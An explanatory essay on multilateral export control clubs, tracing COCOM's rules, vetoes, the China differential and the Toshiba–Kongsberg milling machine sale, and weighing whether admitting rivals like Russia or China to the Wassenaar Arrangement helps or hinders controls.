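# From COCOM to the Wassenaar Arrangement: admitting former adversaries to export control clubs

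## What an export control club is and how it decides

An export control club, which officials call a regime, is an informal group of supplier states that coordinate which goods and technologies they restrict. The broadest of the four clubs operating today, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and a long list of advanced civilian technology. Its 42 members include the United States, most of Europe, Japan, India and Russia. China, the world's largest exporter of goods, is not a member.

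Members of an export control club can agree to withhold goods from a rival if they keep it out. If they admit it, they may persuade it to restrict its own exports, but they also give it a vote. COCOM, the Western club of the Cold War, excluded the Soviet bloc, while its successor, Wassenaar, had Russia among its founders in 1996. Members now face the same problem with China. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) warned that China's technical progress could make the control list irrelevant if China stays out, but that admitting it would be a political victory for Beijing. Which risk is larger depends on what the members decide together, what each government decides alone, and what they want the club for.

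### A machine tool and its licence

A control list is the agreed list of items that need a government licence to export. Some are weapons, but the harder cases are dual-use items, which are goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses.

A five-axis machine tool cuts or grinds metal while moving along three straight axes and two rotary ones at once under computer control, so it can produce a complicated curved part without an operator stopping to reposition the piece. *Critical Technology Assessment* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009), a US Commerce Department study, lists aircraft parts and car engines among its ordinary products. Exporters applying for licences had also named moulds for shoe soles and equipment for the artificial insemination of cattle. Machines of the same family make quiet submarine propellers, parts for gyroscopes and components of nuclear weapons. An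 official cannot tell from the machine what a buyer plans to make, and much of the review therefore concerns the buyer.

In the United States the exporter applies to the Commerce Department, which consults other agencies. Together they have 39 days to decide. The clock stops while officials wait for more information about the machine or its user, or when the agencies disagree and pass the case up to a committee. Between 2001 and 2007 the department handled 217 applications for five-axis machines. It approved 184, refused three and returned the other 30 undecided, mostly because the exporter had not supplied the details officials requested. Listing an item therefore does not ban its sale. Delay was the main problem for American exporters. A licence for China took about three and a half months on average, while Swiss firms waited two to four weeks.

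### Why one supplier's refusal achieves little

American makers told the department that export controls had cost them about $95.8 million in five-axis sales between 2005 and 2008, mostly to China and Russia. German and French makers often got the business instead. These are estimates by companies with an interest in looser controls, and one firm accounted for $65 million of the total. But whatever the exact losses, if one government refuses a sale and a foreign competitor offers an equally good machine, the buyer still gets its machine and the refusing country only loses an order.

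Germany and France were members of Wassenaar and had the same type of machine on their control lists, but business still moved there from the United States. Undercutting is when one member approves a sale that another has refused. Many of the lost American sales did not meet that definition, because the US government had been slow or had attached heavy conditions without refusing the sale.

States form export control clubs to refuse sales together, which works only to the extent that the main suppliers are members. Watts and colleagues found that makers in China and Taiwan, both outside Wassenaar, could already build five-axis mills about as accurate in linear positioning as American ones. They recommended easing US controls on machines with such foreign equivalents. Once a rival can make and export an item, the club has more reason to want its cooperation but has lost much of its hold over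 the rival, which can now supply itself.

### The clubs now operating

Brockmann and Héau count four main clubs in *The multilateral export control regimes*. The membership figures below are theirs and date from the end of 2023. The Australia Group's total includes the European Union as a member in its own right.

| Club | What its members control | Members | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
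| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear materials and technology, and related dual-use items | 48 | Member | Member |
| Australia Group | Chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could serve chemical or biological weapons | 43 | Outside | Outside |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles and drones able to carry weapons of mass destruction, and the technology for them | 35 | Member | Outside |
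| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and related dual-use items | 42 | Member | Outside |

None of the four clubs is based on a treaty. Their guidelines and lists are political commitments, so a member that ignores them breaks no international agreement. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes Wassenaar as a voluntary association with no formal means of enforcing compliance. The controls get their legal force from each member's own statutes.

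The European Union shows how club decisions become law. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) combines the controls agreed in all four clubs into one annex to a regulation that is binding in every EU country. In the UK government's control list (2025), codes in the margin show which club an entry came from. Updating the law takes time. Wassenaar's members agreed their 2025 changes in early December of that year. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the Commission announced the matching update to EU law on 14 September 2026, and the Council and the European Parliament then had two months to examine it.

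Governments outside the clubs also borrow from the lists, since members publish them. China's justice ministry said in 2024 that some of the dual-use items China controls, including drones, come from the Wassenaar list. A rival can follow part of a club's policy this way without belonging to it. Joining would give it a vote and access to the members' confidential exchanges about suspicious buyers and refused licences. A club can therefore expect to gain less by admitting a state that already copies its list, though copying entries doesn't guarantee strict licensing.

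### Three decisions and the veto

Members may decide jointly what goes on the list, whether a given sale goes ahead, and who may join, or they may leave any of these decisions to individual governments. The four present clubs make their joint decisions by consensus, as Salazar (2024) points out in a paper for the Elcano Institute, a Spanish think tank. A decision passes only if no member objects, so each member holds a veto. The usual defence of this rule is that, with no treaty to compel them, governments are more likely to carry out a control they have all accepted. *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual use export controls*, a teaching text from nonproliferation-elearning.eu, notes this advantage.

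The effect of a veto depends on what happens when members fail to agree. If they can't agree on a change to the control list, the list stays as it is. Because technology changes, it matters that one objecting member can keep a new item off the list or an outdated one on it. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the members dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems that no longer had military significance. Adding new technologies has been harder. Russia has been using its veto against additions in the three clubs it belongs to, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls this arguably the clubs' most significant challenge.

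When an item is blocked from a club's list, a willing government can still control it under national law, but the members have no shared commitment to do so. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein explained in the trade journal WorldECR (2022) that the laws of most American allies had long allowed them to control little beyond the clubs' lists. An item kept off the list in Vienna was therefore hard to control in many countries. The allies' response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed that they could change those laws.

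For individual sales, the default can be the reverse. If a club requires all members to consent before anyone exports a listed item to a target country, as COCOM did, a single objector can stop the sale. This kind of veto gives the most power to the strictest member, whereas a veto over additions to the list gives the most power to the most permissive one. COCOM and Wassenaar are both known for their vetoes, but these had different functions, so a veto is not in itself a strength or a weakness of a club.

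The alternative to joint consent is national discretion, under which each government decides alone whether to license a listed export. The founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) makes the decision to transfer or deny an item the "sole responsibility of each Participating State". A member that objects to another's sale can only try to persuade it. In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, used to print the most advanced chips, from the Dutch company ASML. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, but the United States had no vote on the Dutch licence. American officials reportedly lobbied the Netherlands to refuse it.

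Such disagreements arose well before that order. William Reinsch, then the US under secretary of commerce for export administration, told a Senate hearing in April 2000 that the most advanced industrial economies in Wassenaar saw China as an important market and not as a threat. These countries were US allies, and their reluctance to refuse Chinese buyers had nothing to do with Russia's membership. Washington could not overrule them because each member made its own export decisions.

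National discretion also protects members from one another, because joining a club gives a state no right to buy freely from the rest. In 2009, when Watts and colleagues wrote, American firms could ship five-axis machines without a licence to 31 countries. Russia was not among them, although it had been a Wassenaar member for more than a decade. A club can therefore admit a rival while its members continue refusing to sell to it, provided that each member makes that decision separately.

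The founding members would probably not admit a rival on the same terms if sales needed joint consent. A rival with a veto over every licence could hold up its competitors' exports to third countries and would have a say over sales to itself. Few governments would give that power to a state they distrust. Deciding to admit a rival therefore pushes the founders towards looser rules, which makes it hard to separate the effects of membership from those of the rules. Exclusion would not necessarily have kept the rules tight, however, because governments that want to sell have their own reasons to prefer national discretion, whoever the other members are.

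Wassenaar admits new members by consensus. An applicant should produce or export the relevant goods, run effective controls and follow international non-proliferation norms, but any one of the 42 members can keep out a state that meets these criteria. Expulsion also requires consensus, including the vote of the state in question, so members that admit a rival are in effect accepting the risk of how it behaves for as long as the club exists. Wolf and Weinstein concluded in their WorldECR article that Russia could not lose its seat without agreeing to it, even after invading Ukraine, a fellow member.

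Accounts differ on whether China has ever applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI writes that China applied in the 2000s and that the application stalled over China's record on proliferation, the spread of sensitive weapons and technology. A diplomatic source in Vienna said, in another newspaper's story carried by The Star, that China had never applied.

### What a club is for

An export control club can preserve its members' military lead by withholding technology from a named rival state or bloc, as COCOM did. The target has to stay outside the club because it would not vote to deny itself technology. Wassenaar's members agreed at the start that the arrangement would not be directed against any state or group of states. Wolf and Weinstein see that commitment as one reason to set up an additional club of "techno-democracies", which could address China's pursuit of dominance in key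 technologies as well as problems that the existing clubs cannot handle with Russia as a member.

Another purpose is to keep goods from third parties. Wassenaar's stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods, and its members later added the aim of keeping such goods from terrorists. For this purpose, a rival that makes the goods is more useful as a member than as an outsider, because outside the club it could sell to buyers that everyone else has turned away. This works only if the members broadly agree on which buyers are dangerous and what to do about them. Even close allies have found this difficult. At the hearing in 2000, Senator Fred Thompson observed that the United States and its allies agreed that certain countries were a concern but disagreed on how to treat them.

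Clubs can also help members carry out limits they have accepted for themselves. The members of the Australia Group (2025) support the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, and they use export licensing to keep their own industries from supplying programmes that those treaties forbid. They retain what their chair calls "sovereign control" over each licence. A rival that has accepted the same ban has, at least on paper, the same reason to join. An export control club is poorly equipped to check whether the rival honours the ban, since its members compare lists and licences and do not inspect one another's weapons programmes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a treaty body, is responsible for checking compliance with the chemical weapons ban.

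One list can serve all of these purposes, so governments can agree on the entry for a five-axis machine while wanting different things from it. Reinsch testified that some Wassenaar members did not regard China as a target and wanted it to join. China's foreign ministry complained in 2022 that "certain countries" were trying to turn the existing clubs into a new COCOM.

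## COCOM's rules for a club that shut out the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. Its members agreed on goods to withhold from the Soviet Union, its allies in Eastern Europe and communist China, and they gave one another a say over individual sales. No target country was a member. The members still disagreed, and their disagreements help show which of Wassenaar's later problems could have arisen without Russia as a member.

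### Founding and membership

The United States had controlled exports during the Second World War, and Congress decided in 1949 to keep those powers in peacetime. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies study, reports that participants in the debate recalled Japan's use of American exports against Americans. A newer reason for controls was that NATO was coming to rely on better weapons to offset the larger Soviet forces, so a sale that narrowed the technological gap weakened the alliance's defence.

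An American embargo would have become less effective as European factories recovered and could supply the same goods. By 1949 British and French officials were also worried, particularly about Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, and they took the lead in persuading other European governments. In *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, Casey (2023) notes that American policymakers preferred that Europeans lead because they thought the talks would be more likely to succeed. The governments set up a Consultative Group of senior officials to make policy and a Coordinating Committee of experts to do the daily work. The senior group soon stopped meeting, and the committee took over its role.

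American aid may also explain why governments joined COCOM. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, compared this aid with the trade that Western Europe stood to lose. In 1949 the aid was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. The US Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the communist states. No president ever carried out the threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. COCOM lasted almost another forty years, so aid does not explain why governments stayed.

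COCOM's first seven members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany followed in early 1950, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, which brought the total to 17. Iceland was the only NATO country that did not join.

### A club without a treaty

COCOM had no charter, and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that its founders had ever put their understanding in writing. Officials called it a "gentlemen's agreement". Several European governments doubted from the start that a peacetime embargo was legal. They also expected criticism at home for joining an American campaign against the communist states. Washington disclosed COCOM's existence only in 1953, after members of Congress complained that the allies were not doing their part.

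Long after that, some governments still made informality a condition of their membership. In the late 1970s West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because France and others would refuse to acknowledge it publicly. Parliaments would also have had to debate the embargo openly. In *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (1991), a history of the club, Raanan reports that West European delegates resisted an American attempt in the 1980s to base COCOM on a treaty.

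COCOM's members wrote their procedures into notes attached to the control lists, and each government then put the lists into its own law. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, describes a headquarters with a staff of about 20 in an annex of the US embassy in Paris, with weekly consultations in an awkward L-shaped basement room.

### The three lists and how members changed them

COCOM kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. The first two caused little argument because few members wanted to sell weapons or reactor parts to the Soviet bloc. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. For many years the industrial list had three parts. Members could not sell items in the first part without COCOM's permission. They could sell items in the second part up to a fixed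 quantity. They could sell items in the third part if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

COCOM did not publish its lists, but anyone could work out most of the industrial list from the American government's public one, which marked the items that only the United States controlled. The rest were COCOM's. By one estimate that the Office of Technology Assessment reproduced, the embargo covered 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. By July 1958 the members had cut it to 118.

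The members reviewed the lists every few years. Each could propose changes and others could make counterproposals, but adding or removing an item required unanimity, as it does in today's clubs. The United States usually wanted more controls than the others, while Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan pressed for years for a much shorter list. They argued for ten years over which computers to deny the Soviet military before agreeing in the mid-1980s to drop the less powerful machines from the list. The governments in that dispute were all friendly to one another, so Wassenaar's slowness in updating its list cannot be attributed to Russia without further evidence.

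*An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1987 study, defended unanimity for adding items but argued that the rule did harm when members wanted to remove one. A single objection could keep a control in place that the other members no longer believed in and enforced laxly. As a partial remedy, COCOM automatically approved a proposal to drop an item that had been in commercial use in the West for at least five years, unless another member made a counterproposal.

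### One request, from the exporter to Paris

Suppose a West German firm in the late 1970s had an order from a Polish factory for a machine tool on the embargo list. The firm had to apply to its own government rather than directly to COCOM. If officials in Bonn supported the sale, they sent COCOM in Paris an exception request describing the machine, the buyer and the intended use.

Each of the other members then reviewed the request at home. In Washington the State Department chaired a working group with the departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, and the CIA advised it. These officials considered the machine's specifications, its likely use and whether the Polish factory could buy one outside COCOM. If they disagreed, they referred the case to their superiors.

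COCOM delegates met weekly in Paris to consider export requests, and the rules called for a decision within 18 days. If the committee had not decided by then, it postponed the case for two weeks, after which Bonn could allow further extensions, one week at a time. A member could approve the sale, approve part of it or refuse. It could also ask for conditions, such as a less capable machine or limits on who would use it. COCOM permitted Bonn to issue the licence only if every member agreed.

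If the machine contained American parts, the firm might also need a re-export licence from the US Commerce Department. US law required these licences independently of COCOM's rules, which gave Washington some control over allied sales. The allies resented this, and Britain, France and Canada passed laws to resist it.

Members refused 101 of roughly 5,300 requests between 1974 and 1977, or about 2 percent, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977, although American exporters also accounted for about half of all requests in those years, largely because they led the world in computers. The veto may have prevented more sales than the low refusal rate suggests. Governments sent only the sales they supported to Paris, and they probably held back many that they expected others to block.

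Delay caused more complaints than refusal. When US government auditors examined 76 requests that other members had submitted in 1977, they found that American officials reserved their opinion more often and for longer than anyone else. Some of those officials did not know that COCOM had deadlines. Foreign firms suspected Washington of holding up their sales to help American competitors. French officials more broadly accused members of blocking one another's exports until their own industries had caught up. The National Academies panel looked for evidence that the United States used the procedure this way and found none, but giving competitors a say over each other's orders encourages such suspicion.

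### Whether members could veto each other's sales

Later accounts differ on the committee's power. The Congressional Research Service, in *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006), wrote that consensus in practice gave any member a veto over another's export of a controlled item. Raanan describes COCOM's answer to a request as a recommendation, which implies that the exporting government could ignore it.

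Official documents from the period support both descriptions. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a briefing from the early 1980s, states that unanimity gave any member country a "unilateral veto" in list reviews and licensing, but that COCOM decisions did not bind members under international law. A government that considered a refused sale important enough could declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that members had done so about 12 times in 30 years, a small number compared with 101 refusals in just four years. Governments rarely overrode the veto openly, even though it rested on political commitment alone.

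But the veto did not cover every listed item. By the mid-1980s, COCOM applied several levels of control, depending on how advanced an item was. The National Academies described them as follows.

| Level of control | Procedure for a sale to a target country |
|---|---|
| General embargo | Every member had to approve the sale |
| Favourable consideration | Members reviewed each case and looked favourably on sales that met conditions in the list's notes |
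| 45-day procedure | Members decided within 45 days whether to approve a type of product |
| Notification | The exporting government told COCOM 30 days before shipment and needed no approval |
| Administrative exception | The exporting government decided alone and reported monthly figures |

COCOM thus already let each government decide for itself on sales of the least sensitive goods, as Wassenaar later did for every sale. Members could also tighten or loosen the rules for particular countries. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, they agreed to allow the Soviet Union no exceptions to the general embargo, though they still considered requests for Eastern Europe. At the end of 1985, they let each government decide alone on a wider range of sales to China.

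Governments could also bypass the committee. They often disagreed about whether a machine's technical characteristics put it under the embargo, and a government that decided they didn't had no need to ask for approval. The Office of Technology Assessment found that members were much more likely to keep a difficult case away from COCOM than to override a refusal. Britain, for example, first raised its plan to sell Harrier jets to China in direct, high-level talks with other governments. Nobody outside those governments could count such cases, so the refusal figures understate how often members disagreed.

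### Certificates and neutral suppliers

A Soviet buyer could try to get around the embargo by ordering through a company in a Western country. COCOM's members tried to prevent this with import certificates and delivery verification. Before a controlled item left for another member country, the importer had to give the exporter a certificate from the importer's government confirming that the importer meant to receive the goods and would not re-export them without that government's approval. The exporting government could then ask for proof of delivery. The system made the importing government responsible for the goods after they left the exporting country.

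It worked less well outside the club. Members requested these documents from only a handful of non-member countries, and few checked on the buyers. The National Academies panel called surveillance of exports to such countries the weakest link in the system.

Sweden and Switzerland were a particular problem because they made some of the goods on COCOM's lists, but joining an embargo against one side in the Cold War would have compromised their neutrality. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), note that Washington arranged side deals with both countries. As technology spread, it made similar deals with Austria, Finland and South Korea. The neutrals had reason to cooperate because their industries needed Western technology, and COCOM members decided what to ship them based partly on how well they guarded it. In the late 1970s, American analysts found Swiss and Swedish cooperation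 somewhat unpredictable, but thought neither country wanted to allow a sale that would cause a serious confrontation.

Neutral Austria helped COCOM without joining it. Its firms promised their government that they would respect the conditions attached to imported goods, and Austria required a licence to re-export anything that had arrived with an import certificate. It restricted exports of its own products only to prevent shortages or price swings. An Austrian company could therefore sell an Austrian machine abroad even when it could not freely re-export a comparable American one that was controlled.

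Most agreements with the European neutrals in the 1980s covered COCOM technology but not equivalent products the neutrals made themselves. The United States wanted those products controlled too, but by 1987 none of these countries had come close to accepting all its terms. COCOM could require outsiders to protect its technology in return for access to it, but this gave it much less influence over their own products.

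### What held the members together

Lind and Mastanduno argue that COCOM enjoyed unusually good conditions for cooperation. The Soviet Union threatened many of its members directly, and repeated crises over Berlin, Cuba and the Middle East reminded them of the danger of war. Members also belonged to military alliances against it, either NATO or the US-Japan alliance. They did not all feel equally threatened. Some West German officials thought that without COCOM, Japan would be less careful about sales to Eastern Europe, which was far from Tokyo. But hardly anyone in the allied governments disputed that the Soviet bloc should be denied military technology.

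The members also made most of the technology they wanted to withhold. In the early years the United States was the only source of many advanced products, and later its main competitors were allies that also belonged to COCOM. If all the members refused a sale, the Soviet buyer had few other suppliers. Regular meetings also helped, since each government could see what the others were refusing and judge whether its own exporters were losing orders for nothing.

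Refusing sales also put little of the members' trade at risk. Trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, made up at most 10 percent of COCOM members' total trade, according to a 1983 study that Lind and Mastanduno cite. Some companies depended on Soviet orders, and European governments hoped that trade would improve relations with the East, but no member's economy depended on the Soviet bloc the way several of today's chip-producing countries depend on China. Serious violations still occurred, including sales by Japanese and Norwegian firms in the 1980s, but these conditions gave governments reasons to stay in the club and repair it.

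When the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed French officials in the late 1970s, most wanted COCOM to become a loose framework with general guidelines and no discussion of individual sales. One said that France wanted to judge for itself how to protect itself from the Russians. The interviews were not a representative sample, but the office found the views in each country fairly uniform. At least one major ally therefore wanted national discretion while the Soviet Union was still COCOM's main target, almost two decades before Russia joined the Wassenaar Arrangement.

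## How tightly COCOM was enforced: the China controls and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

Lind and Mastanduno call Wassenaar far looser than COCOM. This is true of the rules, because COCOM's members could block one another's sales. But each government issued its own licences and ran its own customs service, and COCOM could not punish a member that ignored its decisions, so how strict the embargo was in practice depended on the member governments. In the 1950s, members sold China far more than the rules implied, and in the 1980s two of them licensed a sale of machine tools that seriously damaged COCOM.

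### The China differential and Britain's break with it

During the Korean War, when Chinese troops fought American and allied forces, the United States led the creation of ChinCom, a body linked to COCOM that ran controls on trade with China. Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, describes its restrictions as more stringent than those on the Soviet Union. Officials used the term "China differential" for the goods that members could sell to the Soviet Union but not to China. The United States went further and banned all its own trade with China.

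The differential widened after the fighting in Korea ended, when COCOM's members shortened their lists for the Soviet bloc in 1954 without making the same cuts for China. A British or Japanese factory could now sell more kinds of goods to the Soviet Union, which was a much stronger military power than China and could in principle pass the goods on to its ally.

Members that wanted Chinese orders asked for exceptions. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, put the value of embargoed goods in these requests at $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. By then, Kalijarvi told the US secretary of state, the exceptions had seriously weakened the controls. The United States had blocked every attempt to revise the controls, and its veto could keep an item on the China list, but the list was preventing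 fewer and fewer sales.

In December 1955 the US National Security Council was already discussing a British decision to reduce controls unilaterally, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. In January 1957 American officials urged their allies to tighten controls on both China and the Soviet bloc, but most wanted to relax those on China. Kalijarvi worried that the dispute would divide the United States from Britain and France, and supported a compromise that would ease some controls on China and tighten some on the Soviet bloc. The State Department announced a similar offer in April. The news report *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*, in the Papers Past archive, attributed the offer to British and Japanese pressure.

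The British government did not accept the terms. It considered it "farcical" that goods could go to Russia but not to China, and the other members except the United States reportedly agreed, according to *Trade with China* (1957), in the New Zealand newspaper the Press. On 27 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that the differential should not continue, according to Hansard (1957), the official record of parliamentary debates. A week later the government promised to license for China everything that British firms could send to the Soviet bloc without a licence. Hansard records a minister telling Parliament on 4 June that Britain had ended the differential and that finding orders was now up to businessmen. Other members followed, and Marks dates ChinCom's absorption into COCOM to the same year.

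China may not have gained much technology from the change, since COCOM's ordinary controls still applied to exports there. The CIA estimated that reducing ChinCom's controls to COCOM's level could save China about $35 million in prices and transport costs, which suggests that China was already getting many of the goods and paying extra for them.

No adversary belonged to ChinCom, and the governments that ended the differential were among Washington's closest allies. Because the members could not agree unanimously to change the rule, Britain changed its own practice.

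### Easier terms for China in the 1980s

The United States controlled exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union until the Nixon administration ended this difference in US controls as part of its opening to Beijing. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington began to favour China. According to Marks, the Carter administration approved sales of non-lethal military equipment, and the Reagan administration adopted a "two times" policy, which allowed China to buy technology at twice the level permitted for the Soviet Union before the invasion.

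In 1983 the Commerce Department moved China into the same licensing group as Japan and the West European members of NATO, but still divided exports to China into three zones. Most applications fell into the green zone, which included many computers and machines for making semiconductors. Officials decided yellow-zone applications case by case because the goods could threaten American interests, and they normally refused anything in the red zone. COCOM eased its own controls on China at the end of 1985.

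Western governments used access to technology to draw China closer to them and away from Moscow, without offering it a seat in COCOM. They could also withdraw that access. After Chinese troops crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, the United States suspended export licences for satellites, arms and crime control equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. If China had been a member of COCOM, it could have used its vote to retaliate.

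### Eight milling machines for Leningrad

The most damaging known breach of COCOM's rules began when a spy ring led by John Walker, who later pleaded guilty to passing US Navy secrets to the KGB, alerted Moscow to how well American forces could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, explains that this noise comes mainly from the pressure changes the blades cause in the water and the distinctive sound they make as they cut through the hull's wake. A smoother, more precisely shaped propeller is quieter, but making one requires a very large milling machine that can move along many axes at once.

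In 1980 a Soviet trading organisation called Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki took the order to Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics group Toshiba held a narrow majority. Toshiba Machine sold through its usual export broker, C. Itoh, to avoid making Japanese officials suspicious. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, agreed to supply the software for designing propellers and the computers that would guide the machines.

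King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) dates the first deal to April 1981. It covered four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. A second deal in April 1983 covered four five-axis machines for $10.7 million. All eight went to Leningrad, where the five-axis machines were working by late 1984.

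COCOM prohibited sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independently controlled axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's trade ministry that the first four machines had only two axes and were for an electricity utility. It described the later four as drilling machines. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers would run simpler equipment at a civilian site. Because the machines described in the application were below COCOM's threshold, Japan had no reason to send an exception request to Paris, and no other member had a chance to veto the sale.

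Nobody in the Japanese government checked whether the exported machines matched the licence. One Japanese newspaper reported that ministry staff had advised Toshiba on ways around the rules. Over 18 months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the first machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed none of this until 1985.

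Accounts of how the sale was discovered conflict. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager had threatened to expose it unless someone paid him to keep quiet, and had written to COCOM when no one did. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from clues. The public learned of the sale from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987. The Christian Science Monitor reported that a US law firm that investigated the sale had concluded that Toshiba Machine's most senior managers authorised it.

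The weak point was licensing in Norway and Japan. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, according to Wrubel, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. Japan had 34 inspectors for COCOM cases. Wassenaar also leaves licensing and customs checks to each government, so it would have had this weakness even if Russia had not joined.

### How much quieter the submarines became

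American officials made very large claims about the damage. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over the next 15 to 20 years to counteract this. Senator Jesse Helms told Congress that NATO could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but now only from ten.

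Other estimates were much lower. Wrubel also cites a figure of more than $10 billion for modifying American detection equipment, and Marks gives a figure of up to $8 billion. King's College London found allegations ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. Because the figures vary a hundredfold, none is a reliable measure of the machines' effect. Most estimate the cost of restoring the US Navy's earlier advantage, which would measure the harm from the sale only if the machines had caused all of the improvement in Soviet submarines.

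There are reasons to doubt that the machines made Soviet submarines quieter. Soviet designers had made advances of their own, and their newest attack submarines were about 100 times quieter than older classes, a change that involved far more than propellers. American officials first thought that the shipyard used the nine-axis machines to make submarine propellers, but later concluded that it used the five-axis machines for those and the larger machines for aircraft carrier propellers. Toshiba argued that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for submarine propellers, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba*. The company had an interest in saying so, but French firms had indeed been selling such machines.

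### French sales and an American refusal

Lind and Mastanduno write that Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar machines in violation of COCOM's rules. The French said in their defence that the machines were only "slightly above" COCOM's limits, that the sales dated from a period when détente, the easing of superpower tension in the 1970s, was in fashion, and that COCOM did not work very well. The French sales helped to weaken COCOM, because a Japanese company that obeyed the rules was now losing orders to French companies that broke them.

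An American company, Cyril Bath, had run into the same problem in 1976, when it wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because French presses were available, and asked COCOM for an exception. COCOM turned it down because France had never admitted supplying comparable machines. Investigators found that French firms had in fact exported them without asking COCOM, so the veto stopped only the sale that Washington had reported.

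Kongsberg was involved in more than the Toshiba deal. After a seven-month inquiry, Norway's government reported that other European countries had bought the company's control units, attached them to milling machines and re-exported them to the Soviet Union. Two more had gone to China. The Los Angeles Times, in *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, reported that US Senate staff were pressing France, Italy, West Germany, Britain and Japan to investigate.

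### Penalties and reforms

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. It also barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to the Soviet bloc for three months. The chairman and president of the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, resigned, although Wrubel found no evidence that the parent had known of the sale. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the sale. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired before the arrests.

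Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate approved an amendment by Jake Garn that would have shut Toshiba Corporation, Kongsberg and their subsidiaries out of the American market for two to five years. IBM, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard and other large companies lobbied against it because they depended on Toshiba's products. Apple, for example, had no other supplier for one of its printers.

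The Reagan administration also opposed the amendment. It feared that other countries would retaliate and that allies would become less willing to stay in COCOM if Washington punished their companies on its own. A US government paper in the CIA archive argued that working with Japan and Norway to improve export controls would achieve more than mandatory sanctions. The sale had not involved American goods or technology, so the usual US controls on re-exports did not apply.

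Congress passed a narrower penalty in 1988. For three years, it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg and barred both companies and Toshiba Corporation from US government contracts. The law also authorised the attorney general to seek damages from foreign companies in future cases, to cover the cost of restoring American military preparedness.

The changes in Japan and Norway probably did more for enforcement. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for breaking COCOM's rules from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. It also gave its foreign ministry a role in controls that the trade ministry had run alone, and offered COCOM more money. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager and reviewed all the firm's export licences since 1970. Norwegian ministers proposed extending the time limit for prosecutions from two years to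 ten, and they increased the licensing staff by about half.

These reforms suggest that an informal club can recover from a serious violation. Both governments had accepted the rule their companies broke, and both depended on the United States for their defence. Japan also had much trade to lose. Even so, COCOM gained no power to inspect or penalise its members.

### Exceptions and espionage

Lind and Mastanduno think COCOM worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo of militarily important goods. In the 1970s the United States wanted better relations with Moscow and asked for more exceptions, and other members did the same. Lind and Mastanduno put the number at thousands a year. The Office of Technology Assessment's count for 1974 to 1977 averages about 1,300 requests a year, and members refused very few of them.

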